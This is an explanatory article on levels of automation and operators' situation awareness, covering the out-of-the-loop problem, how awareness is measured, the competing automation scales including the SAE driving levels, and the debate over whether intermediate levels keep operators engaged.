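# Levels of automation and situation awareness: do intermediate levels keep operators in the loop?

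## Situation awareness and the problem of taking over from automation

Automation is technology that does part or all of a task that a person would otherwise do, but it rarely removes the person altogether. In a car with partial driving automation, for example, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over whenever the automation cannot handle the situation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and power station crews also supervise automation and take over when necessary. All of these operators need to know enough about what is going on to step in, sometimes within a few seconds.

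Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested 22 drivers on a takeover from automation in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Each driver made a similar 25-minute city commute five times within two weeks. The car handled traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs correctly until about 19 minutes into the last drive, when it approached a construction barricade in its lane. It did not slow for the 10 km/h sign 50 metres before the barricade, nor did it brake or change lanes for the barricade itself. No warning sounded, and the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had just under six seconds between the sign and the barricade.

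Nineteen of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing the sign. Eight of them let the time to collision drop below 1.5 seconds, and two drivers crashed. Before every drive, the experimenter had reminded everyone that they were responsible for watching the road, and a gaze monitor warned them whenever they looked away for more than five seconds. Nobody drove the same stretch manually, so it is unclear how many of the close calls were due to the automation rather than the awkward placement of the barricade.

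The operator is the driver, pilot, controller or plant worker who uses or supervises an automated system. When a computer does the moment-to-moment work, the operator's job is supervisory control, which means setting the goals, watching the results and stepping in when something goes wrong. The level of automation is how much of the task the machine does and how much authority it has to act without the operator. Designers traditionally gave each task either to the person or to the machine. An intermediate level is any arrangement, short of full automation, in which both have a part in the task. Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored these levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, and argued that an operator who keeps a share of the work stays more aware and takes over better. Researchers have drawn up several competing scales of levels, some of which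 also distinguish which part of the work the machine does.

### What situation awareness means

Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with machines, gave the standard definition of situation awareness in 1995. It has three parts: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. For the drivers in Munich, perception meant seeing the barricade and the speed sign. Comprehension meant realising that the barricade stood in their own lane and that the car was not slowing down. Projection meant foreseeing that the car would hit it within seconds unless somebody braked. A driver can have one part without the others, for example by seeing the barricade but assuming that the car is about to stop for it.

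Some researchers do not accept the concept of situation awareness. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in the 1990s that it is only a label for a variety of mental activities. Others think awareness belongs to the whole system of people, displays and tools, and that it is a mistake to look for it in one person's head. Sidney Dekker has warned that investigators can easily use "losing situation awareness" to judge an operator in hindsight. Most experiments on automation still use the three-part definition, and the objections matter most when researchers try to measure awareness.

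### The out-of-the-loop problem

Operators who have been supervising automation tend to be slow to notice that it has failed, and slow or clumsy in taking over the task. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, where the loop is the cycle of looking, deciding and acting that the operator used to perform by hand. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it in a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

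Researchers have offered several explanations, which could all be true at once. The simplest is that people get worse at watching for a rare, unpredictable signal the longer they watch. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite several studies showing that people cannot sustain this kind of attention efficiently for hours. They suggest that mind wandering may also contribute, with the operator's thoughts drifting to something unrelated, perhaps while their eyes are still on the display.

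In over-trust, or complacency, by contrast, the operator could pay attention but sees little reason to. Gouraud and colleagues note that people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Definitions of complacency vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which introduces a questionnaire on people's proneness to it, finds that they share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. The operator may fail to act, act on faulty output, or react too late. Both experts and novices become complacent. Very reliable systems make complacency more likely, but making a system less reliable does not solve the problem. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, yet still did worse than people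 who worked by hand.

Researchers have often measured complacency by whether operators miss a failure or detect it late. Complacency measured this way cannot also explain why an operator missed the failure. That explanation needs separate evidence, such as a record of how often the operator looked at the relevant display.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause in their own experiment was instead the shift from active to passive processing. Someone planning a route has to take in the surroundings and weigh the options, but can approve a machine's route while taking in much less. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), a study of eye movements during supervision, describes how passive supervisors may have trouble finding the source of the problem and choosing the right response when the automation fails. It also distinguishes task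 disengagement from reduced vigilance, with different eye-movement patterns for each, which is a reason to keep these explanations separate.

Automation also changes the feedback that operators get. A driver with both hands off the wheel no longer feels the road through it, and in Munich the "active" symbol stayed lit even though the barricade was straight ahead. Finally, skills decay when people stop using them, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983. This decay takes months or years, so an afternoon's experiment cannot show it.

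Which explanation is right matters for the choice of level, because each suggests a different remedy. If the problem is passivity, giving the operator a real share of the task should help, and this is the main argument for intermediate levels. If the problem is tired attention, doing half of a dull task may be little better than doing none of it. Letting operators see the system fail occasionally might reduce over-trust, and a better display might correct poor feedback. A designer could make either change without changing the level of automation.

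### How researchers measure awareness

Nobody can observe situation awareness directly, and researchers have devised at least 38 tools to measure it. The best-tested kind is the freeze probe. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays, asks questions about the situation and scores the answers against what was happening in the simulation. The best-known version is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

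*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025; Tristan Endsley, not Mica) gives an example from a simulated cockpit, where one task is to keep fuel tanks filled. A perception question might be whether a particular pump is on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in a tank is rising or falling, which the operator can work out only by combining the states of all the pumps that feed or drain it. A projection question might be whether the tank will fall below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds. The 31 participants went through twelve freezes in 24 minutes of simulated flight and answered 18 yes-or-no questions at each freeze, about half of which they would get right by guessing.

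Other methods avoid freezing the task. With real-time probes, the experimenter asks one question at a time while the task keeps running and the displays stay visible, and records the answer and how long it took. In the usual version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators can put off a question until they have time. Operators can also rate their own awareness afterwards. Trained observers can rate what they see operators do, which is common in medicine. Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. Some researchers infer awareness from errors and reaction times, for instance by planting a fault and timing how long operators take to notice it. This last method is a poor fit for the dispute over automation levels because it relies on assuming that awareness and performance go together, which is part of what researchers disagree about.

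Freeze-probe and real-time questions can give different results because they measure different things. A controller who does not remember an aircraft's altitude but knows where to find it on the screen will fail the freeze-probe question but answer the real-time question correctly after a glance. Which result to trust depends on whether awareness is defined as remembering the information or knowing where to look for it. Automation plausibly widens the gap between the two measures, because it removes the need to remember values. A lower freeze-probe score under automation might therefore mean either that the operator has lost track of the situation or that the operator is sensibly relying on the display instead of memory.

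Self-ratings of situation awareness mostly fail to match probe scores. They reflect workload and confidence instead, and people who have just performed well tend to rate their awareness highly regardless of how aware they were. The mismatch is unsurprising, since an operator who has missed something usually does not know it. Eye movements measure little beyond perception, because a person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or one of its variants, four found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure.

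Adding more sensors helps somewhat. Smith and colleagues recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance, and tested how well these signals predicted freeze-probe scores in data not used to build the model. On their scale, 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The results were 0.36 for overall awareness, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. These signals therefore can't yet replace asking operators questions to find out whether they understand what is going on.

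Freeze probes have the strongest evidence. In a 2021 review of 152 studies, Mica Endsley found that SAGAT, a freeze-probe method, detected the difference predicted by theory in 85.5% of cases, and in 94% of the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure. SPAM did so in 64% of cases. None of the 11 studies that checked found that freezes harmed performance or raised workload, whereas 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM did at least one of these.

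These are good numbers, but the technique's inventor compiled them, and critics have objected that filtering results by statistical significance can overstate how well a measure predicts performance. Using a hit rate like this also assumes that the predicted differences existed. It is unclear whether the questions themselves change awareness by showing operators what to watch once the simulation restarts. There is little evidence on whether the measure gives consistent results. And since researchers write new questions for each task, scores from different experiments are not on the same scale. For comparing two levels of automation within one experiment, a properly run freeze probe is still the best instrument available. Researchers who work with professionals in realistic simulators often cannot stop the scenario, and one questionnaire they used instead, in nuclear control rooms, is also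 disputed.

### Workload, routine performance and failure performance

Workload is the mental demand that a task places on the operator. The usual measure is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, along with their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers can also add a second task. The worse people do on it, the more of their capacity the main task must be using. Workload is separate from awareness. A light load frees up attention, but the operator may not use it to watch the automation.

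Routine performance is how well the person and machine do the task together while the automation works. Failure performance is how well the person detects and handles the situation when the automation fails or stops. Many researchers expect more automation to improve routine performance and worsen failure performance. This routine-failure trade-off is nicknamed the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

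In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students watch a simulated air traffic control sector for aircraft that would pass too close to each other. For half the students, the software highlighted pairs flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students worked out which pairs would conflict and dealt with them. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions missed the same 6 of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch unaided.

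Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, but the share they resolved did not differ significantly. Their workload ratings were a little lower, though this could have been chance (p = 0.08). Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment does not show that lost awareness caused the delay. Six failures in 90 minutes is also far more than most operators of real systems ever face, and people are often worst at catching the first one.

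Some of the other results do not fit the standard explanations well. For each point that students' workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed. If operators missed failures mainly because they had too little to do, a higher workload should have made them more likely to resolve these conflicts. Students also caught more of them when their trust in the automation was above its usual level, although an earlier experiment by the same group had found that rising trust slowed people down.

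### Three questions in the dispute

Arguments about intermediate levels tend to run together three questions that need separate answers.

To test whether intermediate levels preserve awareness, researchers must compare several levels on the same task and measure awareness separately from performance. They must also choose the levels carefully, because "intermediate" covers a wide range. Both versions of the air traffic software were intermediate, but they left the students with very different jobs.

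The measured link between situation awareness and performance is loose. Bakdash and colleagues (2022), in *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means that awareness accounts for about 7% of the variance in performance. Individual results could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that a design that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026), in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, drew on 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and reported a somewhat more favorable result, a moderate positive association. Both analyses concern task performance in general. Awareness could matter more when an operator takes over after a failure, because the operator can no longer rely on the automation.

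Level of automation may not be the right thing to vary, because two systems at the same level can differ in how often they fail, whether they warn of their limits, and how much the display shows of what they are doing. The car in Munich would have been at the same level of automation if it had sounded an alarm before the barricade.

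## How levels of automation are defined

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, as a guide to designing better air traffic control. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, calls the list well out of date because computers have overtaken people on many of its items. Such a list also assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine, whereas scales of automation levels describe the arrangements in between. The main scales measure different things, so the same system can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

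### Scales of decision authority

The best-known scale came from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. They set out ten levels for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded the scale in 2000, and Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints their version. In short:

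1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It lists a few options.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts without asking, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts without asking, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts without asking, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
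10. It acts without asking and ignores the person.

Suppose two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other. At level 4, the software suggests that one of them climb 1,000 feet, and the controller gives the instruction. At level 5, the software sends the instruction once the controller clicks to approve it. At level 6, it sends the instruction after, say, 20 seconds unless the controller cancels it. An attentive controller does almost the same work at levels 5 and 6, but if the controller is looking elsewhere, the software sends the instruction only at level 6.

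Moving up a level on this scale can mean different kinds of change. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the options, levels 5 and 6 in what happens if the person does nothing, and levels 7 to 10 only in what the person is told afterwards. The scale covers only the decision, so it has no level for software that detects a conflict and leaves the rest to the controller. Sheridan's 2014 version has nine levels, with one fewer for what the person is told. He wrote then that decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were starting to appear on controllers' workstations, but that nothing comparable to an aircraft's autopilot had appeared there.

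Mica Endsley proposed a shorter scale in 1987 for expert systems in aircraft cockpits, and Endsley and Kiris later used it in their navigation experiment. Gawron describes its five levels. At the manual level, the person does everything. With decision support, the system makes suggestions and the person decides and acts. Under "consensual AI", the system decides and acts, but only with the person's consent. Under "monitored AI", it decides and acts unless the person vetoes it. With full automation, the person does nothing. The consent and veto levels match Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6. Endsley's scale merges all of Sheridan and Verplank's ways of presenting options into one level and omits their distinctions about what the system tells the person afterwards.

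### Scales that divide up the task

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber define a ten-level scale by dividing up the work rather than the decision. They split a task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assign each function to the human (H), the computer (C) or both (H/C). This allows 81 combinations, and their scale includes ten of them.

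| Level | Name | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual control | H | H | H | H |
| 2 | Action support | H/C | H | H | H/C |
| 3 | Batch processing | H/C | H | H | C |
| 4 | Shared control | H/C | H/C | H | H/C |
| 5 | Decision support | H/C | H/C | H | C |
| 6 | Blended decision making | H/C | H/C | H/C | C |
| 7 | Rigid system | H/C | C | H | C |
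| 8 | Automated decision making | H/C | H/C | C | C |
| 9 | Supervisory control | H/C | C | C | C |
| 10 | Full automation | C | C | C | C |

In three of the nine steps from one level to the next, the computer takes on more of one function but the person regains part of another. From level 3 to level 4, the computer gains a share in generating options, and the person regains part of the implementation. At level 7 the computer alone generates the options, but the person selects one without the computer's help and so has more say over the selection than at level 6. At level 8 the person regains a share in generating options but has less say over the selection. An experimenter who plots situation awareness against level number therefore assumes a consistent order that these three steps do not follow.

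Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work differently, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, largely independent of the others. In a hospital, software might pick out abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the infusion pump that delivers it. Alternatively, a doctor might choose the treatment unaided after a fully automated diagnosis. A system is therefore described by four levels, and the ten-level scale of decision authority applies only to choosing an action.

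Each scheme separates functions that the other combines. In the 2000 model, software that interprets radar tracks and predicts conflicts automates a whole stage, analysis, but in Endsley and Kaber's table it can only count as part of monitoring. Endsley and Kaber separate generating options from selecting one, which the 2000 model treats as a single stage. Earl Wiener, an American aviation psychologist, had used just two dimensions in 1987, the computer's share of the monitoring and its share of the controlling.

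The 2000 model was also meant as a method for choosing what to automate. A designer first considers how each option would affect the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. A National Academies panel took a similar approach to air traffic control in 1998. It recommended high levels of automation for decisions with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier decisions, it advised that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option, unless the design guarded against the loss of vigilance, awareness, skills and teamwork.

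### Degree of automation

Profiles are hard to compare, because one system may automate more of the analysis and another more of the action. Degree of automation is an attempt to put them in a single order. It depends on three rules, which all assume that the systems are otherwise alike:

- A higher level within a stage counts as more automation.
- The same level at a later stage counts as more automation.
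- A combination of higher levels and more automated stages therefore counts as more automation.

A system can be written as four numbers, one for each stage, with 0 for manual work, 1 for a low level of automation and 2 for a high level. A system that gives a little help with analysis is (0, 1, 0, 0). The first rule ranks it below a system that does more of the analysis, (0, 2, 0, 0). The second ranks it below one that gives a little help with choosing an action instead, (0, 0, 1, 0). The third ranks it below one that helps a little with analysis and a lot with choosing an action, (0, 1, 2, 0).

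No rule settles the order of (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), because the first has the higher level and the second has the later stage. In air traffic control, the first might be software that finds every conflict and leaves the controller to solve them all. The second might leave the controller to find the conflicts, then list some possible manoeuvres for any pair of aircraft the controller selects. To rank them, researchers would need to know how many steps of level equal one step of stage, and the researchers who set out these rules doubt that anyone can measure that. The uneven steps in Endsley and Kaber's scale involve the same kind of trade-off.

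Other pairs are easy to rank. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, for example, the software that resolved conflicts had a higher degree of automation than the software that only highlighted aircraft. Even then, the order only ranks systems, so it cannot show whether one has twice as much automation as another. Researchers also count later stages as more automation by convention, not because of experimental findings.

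### The SAE levels for road vehicles

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016. The levels depend on who controls steering and speed, who watches the road and responds to hazards, who takes over when the automation reaches its limits, and whether the system works everywhere.

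| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2 | Partial | Car | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3 | Conditional | Car | Car | Person, on request | Set conditions |
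| 4 | High | Car | Car | Car | Set conditions |
| 5 | Full | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a person could drive |

SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes the main changes in this edition, which SAE produced with the International Organization for Standardization. The edition draws a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and adds terms for remote support. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) reports that Levels 1 and 2 are now called "driver support systems", while Levels 3 to 5 are still called "automated driving systems". The main boundary is therefore between Levels 2 and 3, the point at which the person no longer has to watch the road.

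A level of automation describes the feature in use rather than the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a side street. The level also describes the role that the designers intended for the driver, even if the driver neglects it. SAE gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a distance from the car ahead. That person still has the role of driver. Researchers therefore cannot infer from the level whether drivers are doing what their role requires.

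SAE leaves out systems that act only for a moment, including automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, because they do not change the driver's role. It also leaves out warnings.

### One lane-keeping system on every scale

Cars can help drivers stay in their lane in several ways. A lane departure warning sounds when the car drifts over the line. Lane keeping assistance briefly steers the car back. Lane centring steers continuously while the driver watches and can override it by turning the wheel. Here is roughly where each would fall, looking only at the task of keeping the car in its lane, except in the SAE row:

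| Scheme | Warning | Brief correction | Continuous steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 1 | 7, for a moment | 7 |
| Endsley (1987), five levels | Manual | Veto | Veto |
| Endsley and Kaber, 1 to 10 | No matching level | No matching level | 9 |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | High for information, none for action | High at every stage, for a moment | High at every stage |
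| SAE, 0 to 5 | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme | 1, or 2 if the car also controls speed |

Some of these placings are debatable. A warning could count as a suggestion to steer back, which would put it at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It fits no level on Endsley and Kaber's scale, because none of their ten combinations has the computer share the monitoring while the person does everything else. But no reasonable adjustment would make the scales agree on continuous steering, in the last column. It is one step below full automation on Endsley and Kaber's scale, but only one or two steps above no automation on SAE's.

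Definitions of automation levels differ because they cover different tasks. When a car does nearly all the steering, the driver only supervises that task but still has to watch for hazards and respond to them. The same car can therefore be "high automation" in an experiment that classifies only the steering and "partial automation" in a regulation that classifies the whole task of driving. In the broad sense, intermediate automation covers everything from a warning beep to a car that steers itself.

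A single SAE level can also include systems that leave the driver with quite different work. The Level 2 car in the Munich experiment handled traffic lights by itself, while a simpler Level 2 car might only stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. The driver of the simpler car has to stop the car at every red light, which is a frequent reminder of what it cannot do.

### Criticisms from people who tried to use levels

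Some of the criticism comes from aviation, where airlines have tried to base their cockpit rules on levels. Gawron mentions operators who recognise only three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels but dropped them after using them in training and operations. These airlines had concluded that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Jamieson and Skraaning reprint the passage in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

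Defining levels caused trouble because pilots can switch parts of the automation on and off independently. One pilot may steer by hand while the autothrottle controls the engines, and another may set the thrust by hand while the autopilot steers. Neither cockpit is clearly more automated. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, summarised the wider finding that policies had focused on the automated systems, or on specified levels, when they should have treated automation as a tool for managing the flight path.

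This is good evidence against giving a whole cockpit a single level of automation, but much weaker evidence against using levels for one function, such as steering. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear power stations, consider separate scales for each stage or system as a possible remedy. They think this risks describing each particular arrangement without giving designers any general predictions. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't affect an experimenter who compares two versions of the same software.

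Jamieson and Skraaning also report on a 2014 Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop about automating oil and gas drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger, said a technical group had spent five or six meetings reviewing the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber. He asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked for confirmation, Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This is one critic's recollection of one session, but the engineers had given the scales serious consideration.

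Regulators who approve new aircraft also work without levels. In *Enough Fluff*, written at the FAA, Kaliardos (2022) explains that specialists may examine hundreds of functions in one aircraft, how each is automated, and what the design assumes about the pilot. A level would hide the details they need. Kaliardos also finds that the middle of a scale tends to be its vaguest part. An FAA plan for urban air taxis had three categories: a human "within the loop" who always controls the systems directly, a human "on the loop" who supervises and can take over, and a human "over the loop" who steps in when alerted. Kaliardos points out that supervision can mean almost any amount of control and monitoring. Pilots already take over by choice and respond to alerts, so they fit more than one category.

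In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objected to how people interpreted levels of automation. Many assumed that a computer takes over a complete task, that a vehicle stays at one level, and that each level is harder to build than the one below. The scales arguably imply none of this. Endsley and Kaber split the task up so that the computer need not do all of it, and an operator can change levels during use. But because the levels are numbered, people can easily read them as a progression, and a designer who does so may treat the highest level as the goal.

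Christopher Miller raised a more basic objection in 2018. Miller argued that relations between people and automation vary continuously and in many ways at once, so any set of levels groups different relations together and treats them as alike. An ordinary email filter, for example, might delete one message unseen, move another to a folder and only flag a third, so a single level would describe most of its behaviour badly. Miller accepts that simplifying can help when it removes distracting detail, but thinks researchers do not yet know enough to tell which details are distracting. If so, they should develop better models before better levels.

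### Criticisms of the SAE levels

Kaliardos uses the SAE levels to show how much a simple scale has to leave out. Driving involves controlling speed, steering, and detecting and responding to events. Each can happen in normal operation or as a fallback, may or may not involve checking that conditions are suitable, and includes both deciding and acting. That makes 24 functional states. If the person or the car could take each one separately, there would be more than 16 million arrangements, most of them pointless. SAE has six levels, and Kaliardos finds the reasons for choosing those combinations unclear. He still thinks the scheme may suit its stated purpose of description.

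Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, criticize the levels much more harshly. At Level 2, the driver does whatever driving the car does not, supervises the car, and decides when it is appropriate to use the automation. They call this leftover allocation, in which engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the person, whether or not a person can do the resulting job. They also complain that the levels cover only who does what, not how the driver and the car should work together. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intended the feature to do.

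SAE defends its taxonomy on the grounds that it "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". The 2018 edition also stated that the levels are names for categories and do not rank merit or technical sophistication. But the US road safety regulator adopted the levels as its own categories, and Canellas and Haga argue that it should not allow cars that steer themselves but depend on a supervising driver. Much of their case is against partial automation, which carmakers could still sell if nobody had called it Level 2. The criticism of the classification itself is that it treats a car with good support for the driver and a car with almost none as equivalent.

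*A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018) examines what should happen at Level 3 after the car asks the driver to take over. In SAE's basic model, the driver is expected to respond, and the car switches off its automation an appropriate time after the request. Inagaki and Sheridan question whether it should switch off if the driver has not responded. Sheridan and Verplank's scale at least defines what happens at levels 5 and 6 if the operator does not respond.

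*Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a simpler scheme for the public. Because buyers are often confused about what their cars can do, they would be told only whether they are "driving" or "riding". This scheme omits the middle category, though engineers would still need a way to describe it.

### The 2018 exchange on whether levels help designers

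In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to these arguments. David Kaber, who co-developed the ten-level scale of 1999, opened it with an article that conceded much of the criticism. According to the trade publication EE World, Kaber listed complaints that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. He proposed more detailed levels, with a description of how people respond to each one. As an example, he drew up alternative driving levels in which the person at Level 3 takes a larger part in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system than under SAE's definition.

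Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail would not help. A scale that predicts human performance needs large amounts of performance data from conditions like those of the new design. Harold Price had written in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would, and they agreed. They also argued that most of the supporting experiments used students doing simple laboratory tasks. After 65 years of unreliable predictions, they suspected that the concept was at fault rather than the amount of evidence. However, they counted those years from Fitts's list, which divides tasks between people and machines and has no intermediate levels, while Sheridan and Verplank's scale was 40 years old.

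Their other complaint was that levels leave out questions designers have to answer. While planning how crews would run highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member should handle all communication with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels.

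Sheridan, who had helped create the levels, largely agreed about their limits. In a passage that Canellas and Haga quote, he explained that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. This position defends the scale as a way of describing systems but gives up the claim that designers can use it to determine the right design.

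Endsley and Wickens defended more of the levels approach than the others did. Kaber (2019) summarises all of their positions in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*. Endsley held that levels are useful but that designers need a model covering more factors, including the interface. In the slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats the level as one choice among several, alongside which functions to automate and when. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens's version relies on degree of automation, and experiments can test its main prediction, the routine-failure trade-off.

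Other contributors wanted different tools. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, saw no use for levels beyond classifying systems. Neelam Naikar objected that the levels record who does a task, but designers also need to know who could do it if circumstances changed. John Lee thought "who does what" was one useful perspective among several, and proposed mapping the network of people, machines and surroundings that affect each other.

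Kaber's 2019 summary describes uses for most of these methods at different stages of a project. Designers would use the 1999 levels at the start to list the feasible ways of dividing the work, and would use degree of automation to consider what would happen if the automation failed. More detailed levels could help during detailed design. For testing prototypes and for daily operation, Kaber recommended other methods, such as observing how people and machines actually divide the work.

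## Arguments for and against intermediate levels

Fitts's 1951 report is usually cited for its list, but it also contains an early argument for keeping operators active. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote its recommendation that people in air traffic control should have active roles, because activity keeps them alert and helps them keep up with the situation. Fitts and his co-authors also doubted that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. Later arguments for intermediate levels build on both points.

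### What operators gain from doing part of the task

The main argument for intermediate levels is that people understand and remember information better when they process it actively, by thinking about it or acting on it. Operators at an intermediate level have to do this for at least part of the task, so they should know more about the situation when the automation fails than operators who only supervise.

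Memory research supports the premise that operators stay more aware of a process when they take an active part in it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cited work showing that people remember data better the more they have processed its meaning. In 1978, Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described the related generation effect, in which people remember a word better if they produced it from a clue than if they only read it. Bainbridge thought something similar happened in chemical plants, although running one is very different from remembering words. Plant operators keep in mind predictions and decisions that they will need later, rather than raw readings, and these take time to build up. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have that time.

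If the argument is right, people who choose or carry out actions should score higher on awareness than people who watch the same task on the same displays. If the watchers did as well or better, that would count against the argument, and this could happen because acting also takes attention. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside were abnormal, but in more depth when the aircraft had an emergency. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, mention experiments in which automated driving improved awareness, which can happen when drivers are motivated to keep watching the road. So the argument must also assume that operators usually gain more awareness from using information than they lose by being busy.

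A second benefit is that operators who still do part of the task keep practicing some of their skills. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots the target. After a long period of supervising, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, and that the next generation of supervisors would not have those skills.

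De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence that automation erodes skills in this way, partly because few operators will agree to give up automation, or manual work, for long enough. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead, then came back one to two years later. For the first 15 minutes they did worse than at the end of their training. That is a small loss after such a long break, but a driver taking over from automation does not have 15 minutes to readjust. Other research suggests that people forget step-by-step procedures faster than how to steer or track something.

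An intermediate level preserves only the skills that operators still use at that level. A driver who steers while the car controls its speed gets no practice at braking. Operators can also practise without an intermediate level. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or time in a simulator. The argument that intermediate levels preserve skills through practice would fail if, after months of use, operators at an intermediate level took over manual control no better than supervisors of highly automated systems who had regular simulator sessions.

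Operators who do part of the task may also notice failures sooner, because they have to look at what they control and can see how it responds. Bainbridge accepts this for the readings operators use to control the process, but adds that they may be poor at noticing changes in other readings. A driver who steers should therefore notice a steering fault early, but may be slow to notice a fault in the speed control. This argument would be wrong if people controlling something took as long to notice a fault in it as people only watching it.

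### Endsley's model of oversight

Endsley's 2017 human-autonomy system oversight model combines many of these ideas. In the version Endsley presented in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), over-trust and passivity both reduce awareness, which makes operators slower to detect a problem, understand it and take over.

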